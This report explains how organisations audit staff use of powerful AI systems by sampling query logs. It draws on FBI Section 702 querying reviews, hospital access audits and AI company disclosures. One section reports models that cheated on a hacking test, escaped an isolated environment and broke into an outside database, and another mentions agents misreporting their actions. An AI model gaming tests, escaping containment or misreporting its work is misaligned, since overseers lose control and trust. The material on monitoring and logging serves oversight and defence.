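# Auditing staff use of powerful AI systems by sampling query logs

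## What a query-log audit is and what it is meant to catch

A query-log audit checks, after the fact, how an organisation's staff have used a powerful AI system or a sensitive database. The query log records who asked the system what, when, through which tool, and what came back. Reviewers sample these entries, usually a small share, and judge whether each use followed the organisation's rules. Intelligence agencies, police forces and hospitals have run such checks on their databases for years. AI companies have published much less about how they check their own staff.

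Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an unreleased model to find weaknesses in a common piece of server software and write code that exploits them. The model complies, and the company's systems store her request, the reply, the time and the tool she used. Three weeks later, a reviewer samples that record and must decide whether the use was proper. The engineer was doing her job if she belongs to the team that tests the model's hacking ability, but probably not if she works on billing, though she may have been helping a colleague. The text of the exchange is the same in both cases, so the reviewer also needs to know what the engineer's role allows and why she made the request.

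### Access control, monitoring and audit

Access control determines who may use a system, and which version of it, before anyone sends a query. If the company had reserved the model for its testing teams, an engineer in billing could not have queried it. Monitoring means watching use, live or soon afterwards, for signs of trouble, such as a burst of requests at night or a model's attempt to connect to the open internet. An audit checks afterwards whether use followed the rules. Unlike a manager's casual reading of the log, it follows a stated method that fixes in advance which records reviewers can draw, how they choose among them, which rule they apply and who receives the findings.

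Monitoring and audit are easy to confuse because both can work from the same log. Offline monitoring, like an audit, happens after the session. Software reads stored AI transcripts and passes suspicious cases to people. This is a triggered review, because people see only the records that were flagged. An audit with a random sample also covers records that no rule, monitor or complaint has picked out, so it can find improper use that the monitors were not designed to detect.

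Published proposals divide access rules, monitoring and review differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, recommends tiered rules on who may use an advanced internal system. It separately recommends oversight bodies that enforce those rules through both technical monitoring and human review. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, separates monitoring from review. In its model arrangement, one executive supports and monitors risk management and must not also run research or product development. A different party, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the arrangements are adequate. The chapter applies this division to risk management in general, but the same reasoning applies to query logs, since the people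 who run a monitor are badly placed to certify that it works.

### Why internal use matters

Staff at an AI company often work with a stronger model than any customer has. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the usual head start at weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. During such a period, no outside tester or customer can notice misuse, and the models can often reach code, training infrastructure and security controls that customers can't access.

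Some staff also use helpful-only models, which are versions trained without the usual refusals and kept for research and testing. A company can't withhold these models from all staff, because testers need a model that answers dangerous questions to learn how dangerous the answers are. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people write virology protocols. Under the EU code, evaluation teams should have the version with the fewest safeguards. Once staff have access to these models, access control can't limit what they do with them, so any further check has to come from monitoring or audit.

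A single employee can also use AI on a larger scale than before. Internal models typically work as agents in research and development, carrying out long tasks on their own, so one employee can start many such tasks with a few instructions. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI had raised the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, and that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Work that once needed a team of colleagues, any of whom might have objected, may now need only one person, which makes the query log a larger part of what anyone else can know about it.

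### What an audit may find

The mildest finding is curiosity, such as when a staff member looks up an acquaintance in a customer database or asks a helpful-only model for something forbidden just to see the answer. Carelessness is nearly as mild. Someone might paste confidential records into a tool that isn't cleared for them, or give an agent far wider permissions than its task needs. Staff who do these things don't intend harm, but they can still break rules that exist for good reason.

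Misuse for personal gain is more serious. An employee might use an unreleased model to find software flaws and then sell them, or trade on business information that a system returns. An employee with a grievance can make the same queries for a different purpose. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state among insiders' motives, and they warn that an insider may work with outsiders who have far greater resources. An audit is weakest against espionage, because a competent spy has a legitimate role, asks for things that fit it and writes down plausible reasons. In a risk report that the guide quotes, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for ASL-3, its security standard at the time.

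People at the top may misuse a system to gain power. Stix and colleagues treat the undetected accumulation of power through internal AI as one of two core threats, because it could disrupt democratic institutions. The glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists senior management first among its examples of insider threats, before disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Unlike the others on the list, leaders may also control the audit.

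The same glossary entry covers hostile operations and accidental leakage of a model, but does not clearly cover misuse out of curiosity. That is reasonable for a code about large-scale risk, but an auditor has to consider such misuse too. If most breaches are minor, most of those found in a random sample will also be minor. These findings can still show whether staff know the rules and whether the log contains enough information to judge a query, but they are poor evidence about spies.

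### Misbehaving people and misbehaving models

The log of an AI session records what both the employee and the model did. A reviewer can check whether the employee had a proper reason for the request and whether the model did anything that nobody requested. The OpenAI incidents in Transformer's article concern the model's conduct. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable unreleased model, cheated on a test of hacking ability, escaped an isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The article describes this as misbehaviour by the models and does not suggest that the staff who ran the test wanted a break-in.

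The article also describes the opposite case, in which a malicious insider uses a well-behaved model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A monitor that looks for deception by the AI may find nothing here, since the model is openly doing what its user asked. Conversely, when an agent acts under an employee's account, the log may show her name beside an action she neither ordered nor knew about. To avoid blaming employees for what agents did, an audit of staff has to record which steps a person took and which an agent took.

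Most public discussion of monitoring concerns the model. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post based on a review of public materials, argues that outsiders should assume a company does not monitor all its internal AI use unless it specifically says it does. The post asks companies to at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. Its main example is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims. The review cannot rule out undisclosed monitoring, so the post is better evidence of what companies disclose than of how they monitor.

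The guide by Delaney and colleagues covers both threats but again asks for more detail about misbehaving models than about misbehaving staff. For models, it asks a company to report what its monitors look for, how often they run, who reviews the output, what fraction of known bad behaviour they catch and how often they raise false alarms. For staff, it asks only whether the company logs all interactions and whether it applies usage analysis or anomaly detection to them. It does not ask for a measure of how much staff misuse these checks would catch. A company could satisfy both sets of requests without any person ever reading a staff query that software had not flagged. Even so, the guide goes beyond current industry practice on insider threats, as its authors acknowledge.

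### Legal duties on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, lists ten matters that such a company's published safety framework must describe. Three of them bear directly on internal use:

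- how the company reviews its safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company;
- how it secures unreleased weights against internal as well as external parties;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that last risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

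The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same list and the same quarterly schedule, and the recipient is an office in the Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Both statutes define catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from an employee who snoops on a customer, or even one who sells a software flaw, will usually fall far below that threshold.

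The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the company that signs it, but it is less clear whether the Act itself covers internal use, as Delaney and colleagues point out. To guard against insiders, the European Commission's chapter calls for background checks, training, isolated environments for models and checks on training data for tampering. It also calls for periodic integrity tests of personnel and a review, at least every six months, of who has access to unreleased model parameters. The review is a form of access control, while the integrity tests are closer to an audit because they examine whether safeguards against insiders work, though they do not examine ordinary queries.

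None of these provisions on internal use requires a company to review its staff's queries, by sample or otherwise. The EU code does require a developer to give the EU's AI Office at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation. Regulators thus already accept that a small random sample helps an outsider judge a larger body of work, but they apply the idea only to tests of the model. The code also bars a company from storing or analysing the test runs of independent external evaluators without their express permission. This protects the evaluators' independence, but some outsiders with deep access may therefore leave no log that the company can audit.

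A duty could still arise indirectly. SB 53 and the New York act both require a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so a company that wrote sampled query reviews into its framework would be legally obliged to carry them out. New York's attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has signed a similar law, SB 315, which from January 2028 will have outside auditors check whether companies follow their own safety plans. However, these laws don't require query reviews from a company that hasn't promised them. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that nothing in the state laws makes safety practices meet a minimum standard of quality.

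### Why organisations sample, and where the evidence comes from

Reviewers can rarely read every query. In a hypothetical company where 3,000 employees each make 40 queries a day, the log grows by 120,000 records daily. At two minutes a record, reviewing one day's log would take 4,000 hours, or a full working day for 500 people. Agents add still more records. Reading everything would also be intrusive, because staff put drafts, complaints and private matters into these systems. It would also expose reviewers to any dangerous material in records from a helpful-only model.

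Software can read every record, so cost alone no longer justifies sampling. People still need to read a sample because nobody knows what the software misses. A company can test the software on past examples of misconduct, but this only shows how well it catches misconduct of those kinds. If people also read a random sample of the records that the software did not flag, they can estimate how much rule-breaking it misses. The estimate is weakest for very rare acts, since a modest sample may contain none. Random sampling also affects behaviour, because an employee who knows the software's rules can word her queries to avoid being flagged but cannot know which of them a person will later read.

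There is little public evidence from AI companies about query-log audits, partly because some of it is deliberately kept confidential. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to put their reporting on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, since a description of the safeguards could help a malicious insider get around them. California and New York both exempt assessments of internal-use risk from their public-records laws. Much of what outsiders can learn about sampled audits therefore comes from organisations with longer experience of sensitive databases, especially intelligence agencies, police forces and hospitals. Courts, inspectors and regulators have sometimes examined these organisations' checks and published their findings. Some evidence also comes from finance and technology companies, which have experience with staff who hold unusual access.

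The comparison has limits. A police database query is usually for something narrow, such as a name or a number plate, and a reviewer can ask which case it belonged to. A request to an AI model can be about anything, may run on for hours, and may result in actions as well as answers. Evidence from database audits is most useful for the parts of an audit that do not depend on the content of the query, such as whether the log is complete and whether reviewers reach every unit. It is less useful for estimating how long a reviewer needs to assess one AI session, or how often two reviewers would agree about it.

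## Making the log complete enough to sample

Reviewers can sample only from the records in the log, which are called the sampling frame. A company could review every entry in its log for a year, find nothing wrong, and still miss an engineer who obtained exploit code through a test script that writes no log entry. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of misuse among logged requests, but it does not measure misuse among unlogged ones.

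An organisation has to work out its coverage before it chooses a sample size. Coverage is the share of all use, logged or not, that is open to review. It can be low even when reviewers read every record they have.

### An unrecorded search tool at the FBI

The FBI had this problem with communications that US agencies collect under Section 702, which lets the government surveil foreigners abroad without individual court orders. FBI staff may search this material, but stricter rules apply when a search term identifies a "US person", broadly an American citizen or permanent resident. Since 2018 the government has had to record every such term. Since April 2024 staff have also needed approval before running these searches, and the Department of Justice has had to audit every search that the FBI identifies as a US-person query.

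Even a review of every recorded US-person query missed some searches, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In about August 2024, lawyers in the department's National Security Division learned of a filter in the FBI's main Section 702 database that let a user pick someone from a list of people in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's communications. The lawyers concluded that each use of the filter was legally a query. The FBI had not treated it as one, so the database neither recorded it nor prompted the user for approval or a written justification.

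The lawyers could not check past use of the filter because it had not been recorded. They reasoned that the filter only narrowed an earlier search, so if that search was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" uses of the filter probably were too. They also judged that staff had probably used it to search for US persons without the required approval and justification. They found no sign that anyone had used it for the most sensitive kinds of search, but could not rule it out. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed the database to record each use as a query, and switched it back on later that year.

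The gap also affects the published totals, which can't include uses of the filter that the database never recorded. The FBI's estimated US-person queries fell from 57,094 in the year ending November 2023 to 5,518 the following year. Much of the fall may well be real, since the FBI had tightened its rules, but the totals can't show how much searching took place through the filter.

The division's lawyers have no access to the database, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during field office reviews and training, and they have periodically found problem functions that way. An AI company could also watch its staff use its tools, which may also contain functions that nobody thought of as queries. For example, a search box over saved transcripts can show a user dangerous output that someone else requested, without sending anything to a model.

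### What each record should hold

A reviewer has to work out from the record what happened and whether the staff member was allowed to do it. Each record therefore needs at least nine fields, besides the time and a unique request number.

| Field | What to store | What it helps a reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The individual who made the request or started the agent | Whom to ask about it |
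| Unit | The person's team at the time | Whether the request fits the job |
| Model version | The exact version and the safeguards in force | How dangerous the answer could have been |
| Tool | The chat window, code editor, script or agent | Whether the request came by an approved route |
| Access level | The permission in force and who granted it | Whether the person was entitled to use that version |
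| Prompt | All input, including attached files and standing instructions | What the person asked for |
| Output | Everything the model returned | What the person obtained |
| Actions taken | Commands, file changes and network connections, with their results | What changed outside the conversation |
| Purpose | The reason for the request | Whether the use served the person's work |

Each log entry should record the person's unit and access level at the time of the request. If the log holds only a name and the audit software looks up the unit later, an engineer who has since moved from billing to model testing will appear to have had the right role when they made the request.

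The log of an agent session needs the earlier messages, because the last thing a person typed may be only "carry on". The agent may also report scanning a server when it didn't, so the log needs the commands it ran and the server's responses. The computer can fill in every field except purpose, which has to come from the person or from another record, such as a work ticket.

An organisation must also decide what counts as one record. The FBI's count of US-person queries rose from about 853,000 to 2.96 million in the year to November 2021. The vast majority of the increase came from a single investigation in which staff used batch jobs, which run many search terms together. Agents create the same problem because one instruction may lead to 400 model requests and 60 commands. If the log stores each step separately and links the steps with a session number, reviewers can sample whole tasks or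 single actions.

### Tying each action to a person

A log usually records the account holder's name, but someone else may have typed the query. If six testers share one account, a reviewer who finds an improper request can't tell from the log which of them made it. Sharing also distorts the sample, because an audit that draws ten records from every account will draw as many from those six people combined as from one colleague with a personal account. Each tester should therefore sign in personally, even if the permission belongs to the team.

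Programs usually reach a model with an API key, a secret string that they send with each request. If an engineer lends her key to a colleague or leaves it in shared code, the log will record other people's queries under her name. Keys that expire within hours and work only from the owner's machine are harder for others to use. The log can also store the device and network address, so that a reviewer can notice when someone uses a key from two places at once. These details don't prove who sent a query, because a person who takes over the owner's laptop will leave a record that looks normal.

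When agents start other agents, an action can be several steps removed from the person who started the first one. Suppose an engineer starts agent A at five in the afternoon and goes home. A starts B and C to divide the work, C starts D, and at three in the morning D copies a file to an outside server. If D runs under a general account for automated jobs, the log doesn't include anyone's name. If D runs under the engineer's own sign-in, the copy is logged as her action, although she was asleep at the time.

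A better record gives agent D its own identity and includes the session number of the agent that started it and the name of the person who began the task. The reviewer can then trace the file copy from D to C, from C to A and from A to the engineer. The engineer is the person to ask about the copy, but the log also shows that D made it. The reviewer can read the instructions passed between the agents to find out where the idea of copying the file came from.

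Some chains have no single person at the start. A scheduled agent may run for years after the employee who set it up has left, so it needs a named owner and a designated successor. An agent may also act on a file that another employee's agent wrote, and the log should then link the action to both employees. The person named as responsible must explain the action but is not necessarily to blame for it.

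A company can enforce all this by making its systems refuse any request that does not include a responsible person's name. That would break some older tools and could block urgent repairs. An emergency account with its own strict log would allow those repairs, but the company would have to make sure staff did not use it routinely.

### How long to keep the log, and who can change or read it

A company has to keep log records for longer than the interval between reviews. If it keeps them for 30 days and draws its sample at the end of a 90-day quarter, it will already have deleted two-thirds of the quarter's records. Reviewers also need time to follow up on what they find. The Department of Justice has up to 180 days to audit a US-person query, so a 30-day log would be too short for that schedule.

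Long retention also creates a risk, because anyone who steals the log gets years of private and dangerous material at once. An organisation can reduce this risk by deleting prompts and outputs after some months while keeping the person, time, tool and request number for years. Reviewers could still count old requests and see who made them, but could no longer judge their content. The organisation should keep any sampled record in full until the review ends.

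Anthropic has looked at retention as part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In March 2026, staff completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve the company's safeguards. In May, Anthropic decided against setting a public goal with a target date, but said it had begun a major project to improve retention for certain future models.

People with technical control of the log may be able to alter it. The basic protection is storage that accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit old ones, run by administrators who do not run the AI systems. A hash chain adds a way to detect changes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and it changes if the data changes. For record *n*, the program computes

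h(n) = H(record n, h(n−1)),

so each fingerprint depends on the record and on the fingerprint before it. If someone edits record 500, its stored fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the later ones once the program recomputes the chain. An administrator who can rewrite the whole log could replace every fingerprint as well, so someone outside that administrator's control should regularly save a copy of the latest one.

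Anthropic said in its October 2026 roadmap update that it now runs a related check on live traffic by signing all its internal token traffic. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a cryptographic signature lets a computer detect whether data has changed since it was signed. Anthropic says that the signing has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Catching one harmless fault shows that the check can work in practice, but it is little evidence of how well the check would work against a skilled insider.

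The signing came out of a project on what Anthropic calls inference verification. The project's prototype runs on production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of model weights. This could make the model-version field more reliable, since a log normally holds only the version that the serving software reported. But signatures and hash chains can't reveal a request that never entered the system they protect.

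Few people should be able to read the log, because someone who can search everyone's prompts can snoop on colleagues far more easily than most of the people under audit can. Reviewers might see only the sampled records, and open the prompt and output only when the other fields leave a doubt. Storage administrators do not need to read the contents, so the company can encrypt them and give the keys to another team. The system should also record every reading of the log, including reviewers' searches.

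### Finding the missing use

To measure coverage, an organisation needs a count of use that does not depend on the log. Billing records often provide one, because an organisation that charges teams for their use of a model has a separate reason to count every request. Suppose that a company's internal bills for a quarter show 10.0 million requests and its query log holds 9.7 million. Reviewers then cannot sample the 300,000 requests, or 3% of the total, that are missing from the log.

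The missing requests may matter more than their small share suggests. Suppose an auditor estimates from a sample that 0.5% of logged requests, or 48,500, were improper. The rate for the whole company would then be 0.485% if all the missing requests were proper and 3.485%, or 348,500 requests, if they were all improper. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing this range requires information about the missing requests, because a larger sample of the log would not include them.

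The next question is whose requests they are. If a faulty connection dropped 3% of records at random from every team, the remaining log would still be a fair picture of the whole. The breakdown could also look like this:

| Unit | Billed | Logged | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineering | 6,000,000 | 5,990,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Customer operations | 2,500,000 | 2,495,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
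| Research | 1,200,000 | 1,135,000 | 65,000 | 5.4% |
| Model testing | 300,000 | 80,000 | 220,000 | 73.3% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,700,000 | 300,000 | 3.0% |

In this case overall coverage is 97%, but reviewers can see barely a quarter of the testing team's work. Those testers are also the staff most likely to use helpful-only models. The cause may be innocent, such as a testing tool that was never connected to the log, but reviewers could learn little about the team from a clean audit until the missing queries are logged.

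Comparing totals is only a start, because errors can cancel out. If the bills show 300,000 more requests than the log, but the log contains 200,000 duplicates, then 500,000 requests are missing. The company should therefore match the bills to the log by request number. A number that appears only in the bills suggests that the log is missing a request, while one that appears only in the log may be a duplicate, an unbilled request or a false entry.

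Billing records can also miss the same use that the log misses. If both systems count requests at the same gateway, neither will record a researcher who loads the model's weights onto a research cluster and runs them there. Compute records, which show who used which processors and for how long, can reveal that kind of use. They are less precise, because processor hours do not convert reliably into numbers of requests and the same machines may also be training models. But they can show that a team used far more computing power than its logged requests and known training jobs explain.

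A company can also test the log by sending a harmless, distinctive request through every tool it knows of and checking that a complete record appears. It should repeat the test whenever a tool changes. The test won't find tools that nobody has listed, so reviewers still need to watch people work, as the Justice Department's lawyers did. If someone copies the weights to a machine outside the company, all these methods may fail, and the remaining defence is to protect the weights.

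### What AI companies report about their logs

The most direct public evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety and surveys them for its index. One question concerns the safeguards that a company requires when it deploys a frontier model broadly to its own staff. Companies can tick any of these:

- measures against misuse that operate while the model is answering;
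- limits on helpful-only models, with temporary access for staff who show a research need;
- logging of all inputs and outputs, kept for at least 30 days;
- a written plan to begin logging once models reach a set level of capability;
- analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity;
- live monitoring, with automatic changes to suspicious outputs.

They can also tick "none of the above" or describe something else. The table below gives the answers from the summer 2025, winter 2025 (*AI Safety Index*, 2025) and summer 2026 (*AI Safety Index*, 2026) editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. "Probably" marks an attribution inferred from the order of the answers and from earlier editions. Zhipu AI was later renamed Z.ai.

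| Edition | Company | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Zhipu AI | Every safeguard except the plan to begin logging later |
| Summer 2025 | xAI | 30-day logging only |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI | No box ticked; pointed to extra safeguards for models with "Critical" capability, which it said it did not yet have |
| Winter 2025 | OpenAI | Same as in Summer 2025 |
| Winter 2025 | Probably xAI | Misuse measures; limits on helpful-only models |
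| Winter 2025 | Probably Z.ai | Limits on helpful-only models; 30-day logging |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic or Google DeepMind | No box ticked; safeguards depend on product, type of harm and use |
| Winter 2025 | The other of those two | No answer |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | No box ticked; described its monitoring of internal coding agents |
| Summer 2026 | Probably Z.ai | Misuse measures; 30-day logging; analysis of all interactions; live monitoring |
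| Summer 2026 | The other three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | No answer |

Two of the three companies in the Summer 2025 edition ticked the box for 30-day logging. In each later edition, only one of five did. Both companies that ticked it in the summer also took part that winter, so at least one of them had stopped claiming the safeguard. The answers do not show whether that company changed its practice or only filled in the form differently.

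These answers are the companies' own claims. In the instructions for its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute invited companies to "showcase" their practices and allowed them to skip questions, so an empty box does not prove that a company keeps no log. The question also covers only broad deployment, which the institute defines as normal use by many teams. A company could therefore tick the logging box truthfully and still keep no record of a model that only a small research group can access. The logging option also does not cover whether each record identifies a person or separates an agent's actions from an employee's.

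OpenAI's 2026 answer gives the most detail about content. The company says its monitor runs across all "standard" internal coding agent deployments and reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool use and the results. That would cover the prompt, output and action fields almost completely. But OpenAI does not say how long it keeps this material, and a script that calls a model directly may not count as a standard deployment.

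Companies also leave some use unlogged on purpose. In the winter survey, three of the five said they did not log or keep outside testers' interactions before a model's release, to protect the testers' intellectual property. OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. Google DeepMind gave the same answer again in 2026, adding that testers share prompts and responses where both sides agree. A company that makes this promise can still count the testers' requests without storing their contents, so that it can tell them apart from staff use missing from the log.

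Anthropic has set the broadest public goal. By 1 January 2027 it aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state, with comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities. It plans to have AI analyse those records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic still listed this as a goal on 19 October 2026, so it was not yet claiming to have such records. The goal covers only "critical" development work, so an employee's use of Claude to look into a customer's affairs might go unrecorded unless Anthropic logs it elsewhere.

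## Recording why a query was made

A purpose record is a written reason for a query, or for access to a system, that a reviewer can check. Without one, a reviewer can see what someone asked but often can't tell whether it was proper, even if the log includes the person's role. For example, a member of the testing team may request exploit code as part of her job, but not code that attacks her former employer's servers.

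A reviewer may not ask the engineer why she made a query until weeks later, when she may have forgotten or had time to think of a good answer. A reason written when she makes the query can also be false, but she has to commit to it before she knows whether anyone will check. The reviewer can then compare it with the query and with records that other people made.

### Forms of purpose record

An organisation can ask for a purpose in four main ways.

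| Form | Example | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Checking that the new patch closes the login flaw" | Some seconds of typing for each query, and more time to review | Staff type something vague or meaningless |
| List of codes | "Model testing" | One or two clicks | Staff pick the quickest option, and one code fits thousands of queries |
| Case or ticket number | "Ticket 4417" | Very little if the ticket already exists | The ticket is real but has nothing to do with the query |
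| Supervisor's approval | "Approved by the head of testing" | Two people's time, and a delay | The supervisor approves everything, or the user runs a different query from the approved one |

A ticket number and one sentence of free text take little effort to enter. The reviewer needs the number to look up a record of the work, and the sentence to see how the query relates to it. Without the sentence, an engineer could attach any open ticket to any query.

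Requiring approval is the most burdensome way to record why a query was made. The FBI requires a lawyer's approval before staff search Section 702 material for a US person, and its deputy director must also approve some sensitive searches. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that some of the sensitive requests had waited for weeks or months. A former deputy director said he had turned down several, but the FBI does not track unapproved requests, so it could not give the inspector general any examples. An approval system should store requests that were refused or sent back for changes, because they are the best evidence that the approver reads the requests.

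### When to ask for the reason

Until 2019, the FBI's rules did not require staff to write down why they were searching for a US person. The procedures that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center proposed in 2018 did require a reason at the time of the query, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re DNI/AG 702(H) Certifications 2018*. That October, the lower court that approves the surveillance found the FBI's practice deficient and suggested written reasons as a remedy. The government appealed instead. It lost on the narrower point that the FBI's records had to show which search terms concerned US persons. The Court of Review did not decide whether the FBI also had to record its reasons.

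The FBI added a reason field in 2019 but let staff choose from a list of ready-made justifications. The lower court doubted that this was effective. In autumn 2021 the FBI switched to free text, and staff had to describe the specific facts behind a search before they could open its results. Justice Department reviewers then found that some staff had used work-arounds to read the results without entering a reason. Since September 2023, the system has required the text before it runs the search, which eliminated those work-arounds.

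Asking users for their reason after the search runs but before they see the results saves effort, since a search that finds nothing needs no explanation. However, the software then has to block every route to the results, and the user may already have learned something from the number of hits. Asking before the search avoids both problems, but users then have to explain even the searches that find nothing.

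Writing the reason after the query causes no delay, which suits emergencies, but it provides the weakest evidence. FBI staff don't have to record a reason for searches about foreigners. When auditors ask about those searches weeks or months later, staff may not remember why they made them and may have to look through old files. Someone who writes a reason afterwards also knows what the search found and can fit the reason to it.

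The share of reviewed FBI queries that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to under 1% in the year to April 2025. The inspector general thinks requiring a written reason probably helped, because it made staff think through the standard before searching, but did not try to measure its separate effect. During the same period, the FBI began excluding Section 702 material from searches unless the user chose to include it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* credits that change and other measures with nearly ending unintentional searches. The figures therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the reason field.

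Writing down reasons also takes staff time. Some witnesses warned the inspector general that extending the rule to searches about foreigners would burden staff who run dozens or hundreds of them. One mid-sized field office has nonetheless required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023. Its staff said that the lawyers could manage the work and that agents liked having the "top cover" of a reason on file. A busier office might find the requirement harder to meet.

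### Emergency access in hospitals

Many hospitals let staff open records outside their normal access when they need to, because a doctor can't wait for approval while a patient gets worse. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) call this self-authorisation, or "breaking the glass", in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*. They explain that the hospital must check such access for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach.

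Those checks are manageable only if staff rarely use emergency access. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital where its use had become routine and widespread. The logs were huge, and many of the reasons recorded in them were ready-made or uninformative. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the logs for misuse was not feasible.

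Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires, a teaching hospital with 750 beds, tried to ask staff for reasons less often. Its system opened a record without a prompt if a rule covered the access. One rule covered outpatient doctors who had seen the patient in the past 180 days or had a visit scheduled. When no rule applied, a window prompted the user to pick a reason from a list or choose "other justification" and type one. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, analysed 20.5 million accesses from July 2013 to June 2014. The rules covered 85% of them, leaving about 3 million that needed a reason.

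Staff typed their own reason about 1.06 million times, and 52% of those entries were nonsense or unclear acronyms. They used the free-text option much less in the second half of the year, and Alassia and colleagues suspect that many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. New doctors also start at the hospital every June or July, which may explain some of the heavier use in the first half. The system did not check whether the patient was under the user's care, so if staff did switch for convenience, the log had fewer unclear entries but was no more informative.

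The readable entries were still useful. Nutrition staff, referrals and billing accounted for 43% of all typed reasons, and the hospital planned to extend its rules to cover cases the free text had revealed. An organisation that keeps receiving the same honest reason should consider writing a rule for it, because staff who get unnecessary prompts learn to click through later ones.

### Finding the reason in other records

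Another approach is to look for the reason in records the organisation already holds, without asking staff. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tried this at the University of Michigan Health System. If Dr Dave opened Alice's medical record, their software searched for a chain of database entries that led from Alice back to Dr Dave. An appointment between the two would count, but an appointment between Alice and another doctor would not, because it doesn't explain why Dr Dave looked.

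The software expresses each kind of reason as a template, a database search that can explain many accesses at once. The simplest template finds every log entry where the patient had an appointment with the user who opened the record. A longer one finds entries where the patient had an appointment with someone in the user's department. Fabbri and LeFevre wrote some templates by hand and had an algorithm search for others that explained at least 1% of the accesses it examined. An administrator can then reject any template that makes no sense as a reason.

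Appointments usually name only the doctor, so at first the software could not explain why a nurse had opened the record. The researchers therefore inferred who worked together from the log itself. They gave each pair of users a score:

W(j, k) = sum of 1/n(i)² over every patient *i* whose record both *j* and *k* opened,

where n(i) is the number of users who opened that patient's record. If only three people opened a record, it adds 1/9 to the score of each pair among them. A record that 100 people opened adds only 1/10,000. A clustering algorithm then sorted the users into groups with high scores. One group consisted largely of cancer centre staff, and another included psychiatric staff and the medical students who were working with them that week.

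The log covered one week and recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The share of accesses that the software could explain varied widely depending on which ones the researchers counted.

| Accesses | Reasons that the software could use | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointment, visit or document with that user, or an earlier access by the same user | 90% |
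| First time that a user opened a patient's record | Appointment, visit or document with that user | About 11% |
| All, on the seventh day | The same reasons as in the first row, plus inferred groups | Over 94% |
| First accesses, on the seventh day | Short chains, with laboratory, medication and radiology records added | About 34% |
| First accesses, on the seventh day | Longer chains that also used the inferred groups | 73% |

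The software counted an earlier access as a reason for a later one, which makes the 94% figure less impressive. The log contained about 500,000 different pairs of user and patient. Each pair has only one first access, so the other 4 million accesses, or 89% of the log, were repeats. If a nurse opened her neighbour's record on Monday without a reason and looked again on Tuesday, the software would count the second access as explained. An auditor can avoid this by accepting a repeat only if the software also found a reason for the first access.

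To find out how often the software gave false explanations, the researchers added an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. With broad groups and the original records, more than 90% of the first accesses that the software explained were real. With the laboratory, medication and radiology records added, the figure fell to 66%. Even the better result is weak evidence that the software can detect snooping, since real snoopers don't choose patients at random. A nurse who reads the record of a colleague on her own ward may have the connections that the software counts as an explanation.

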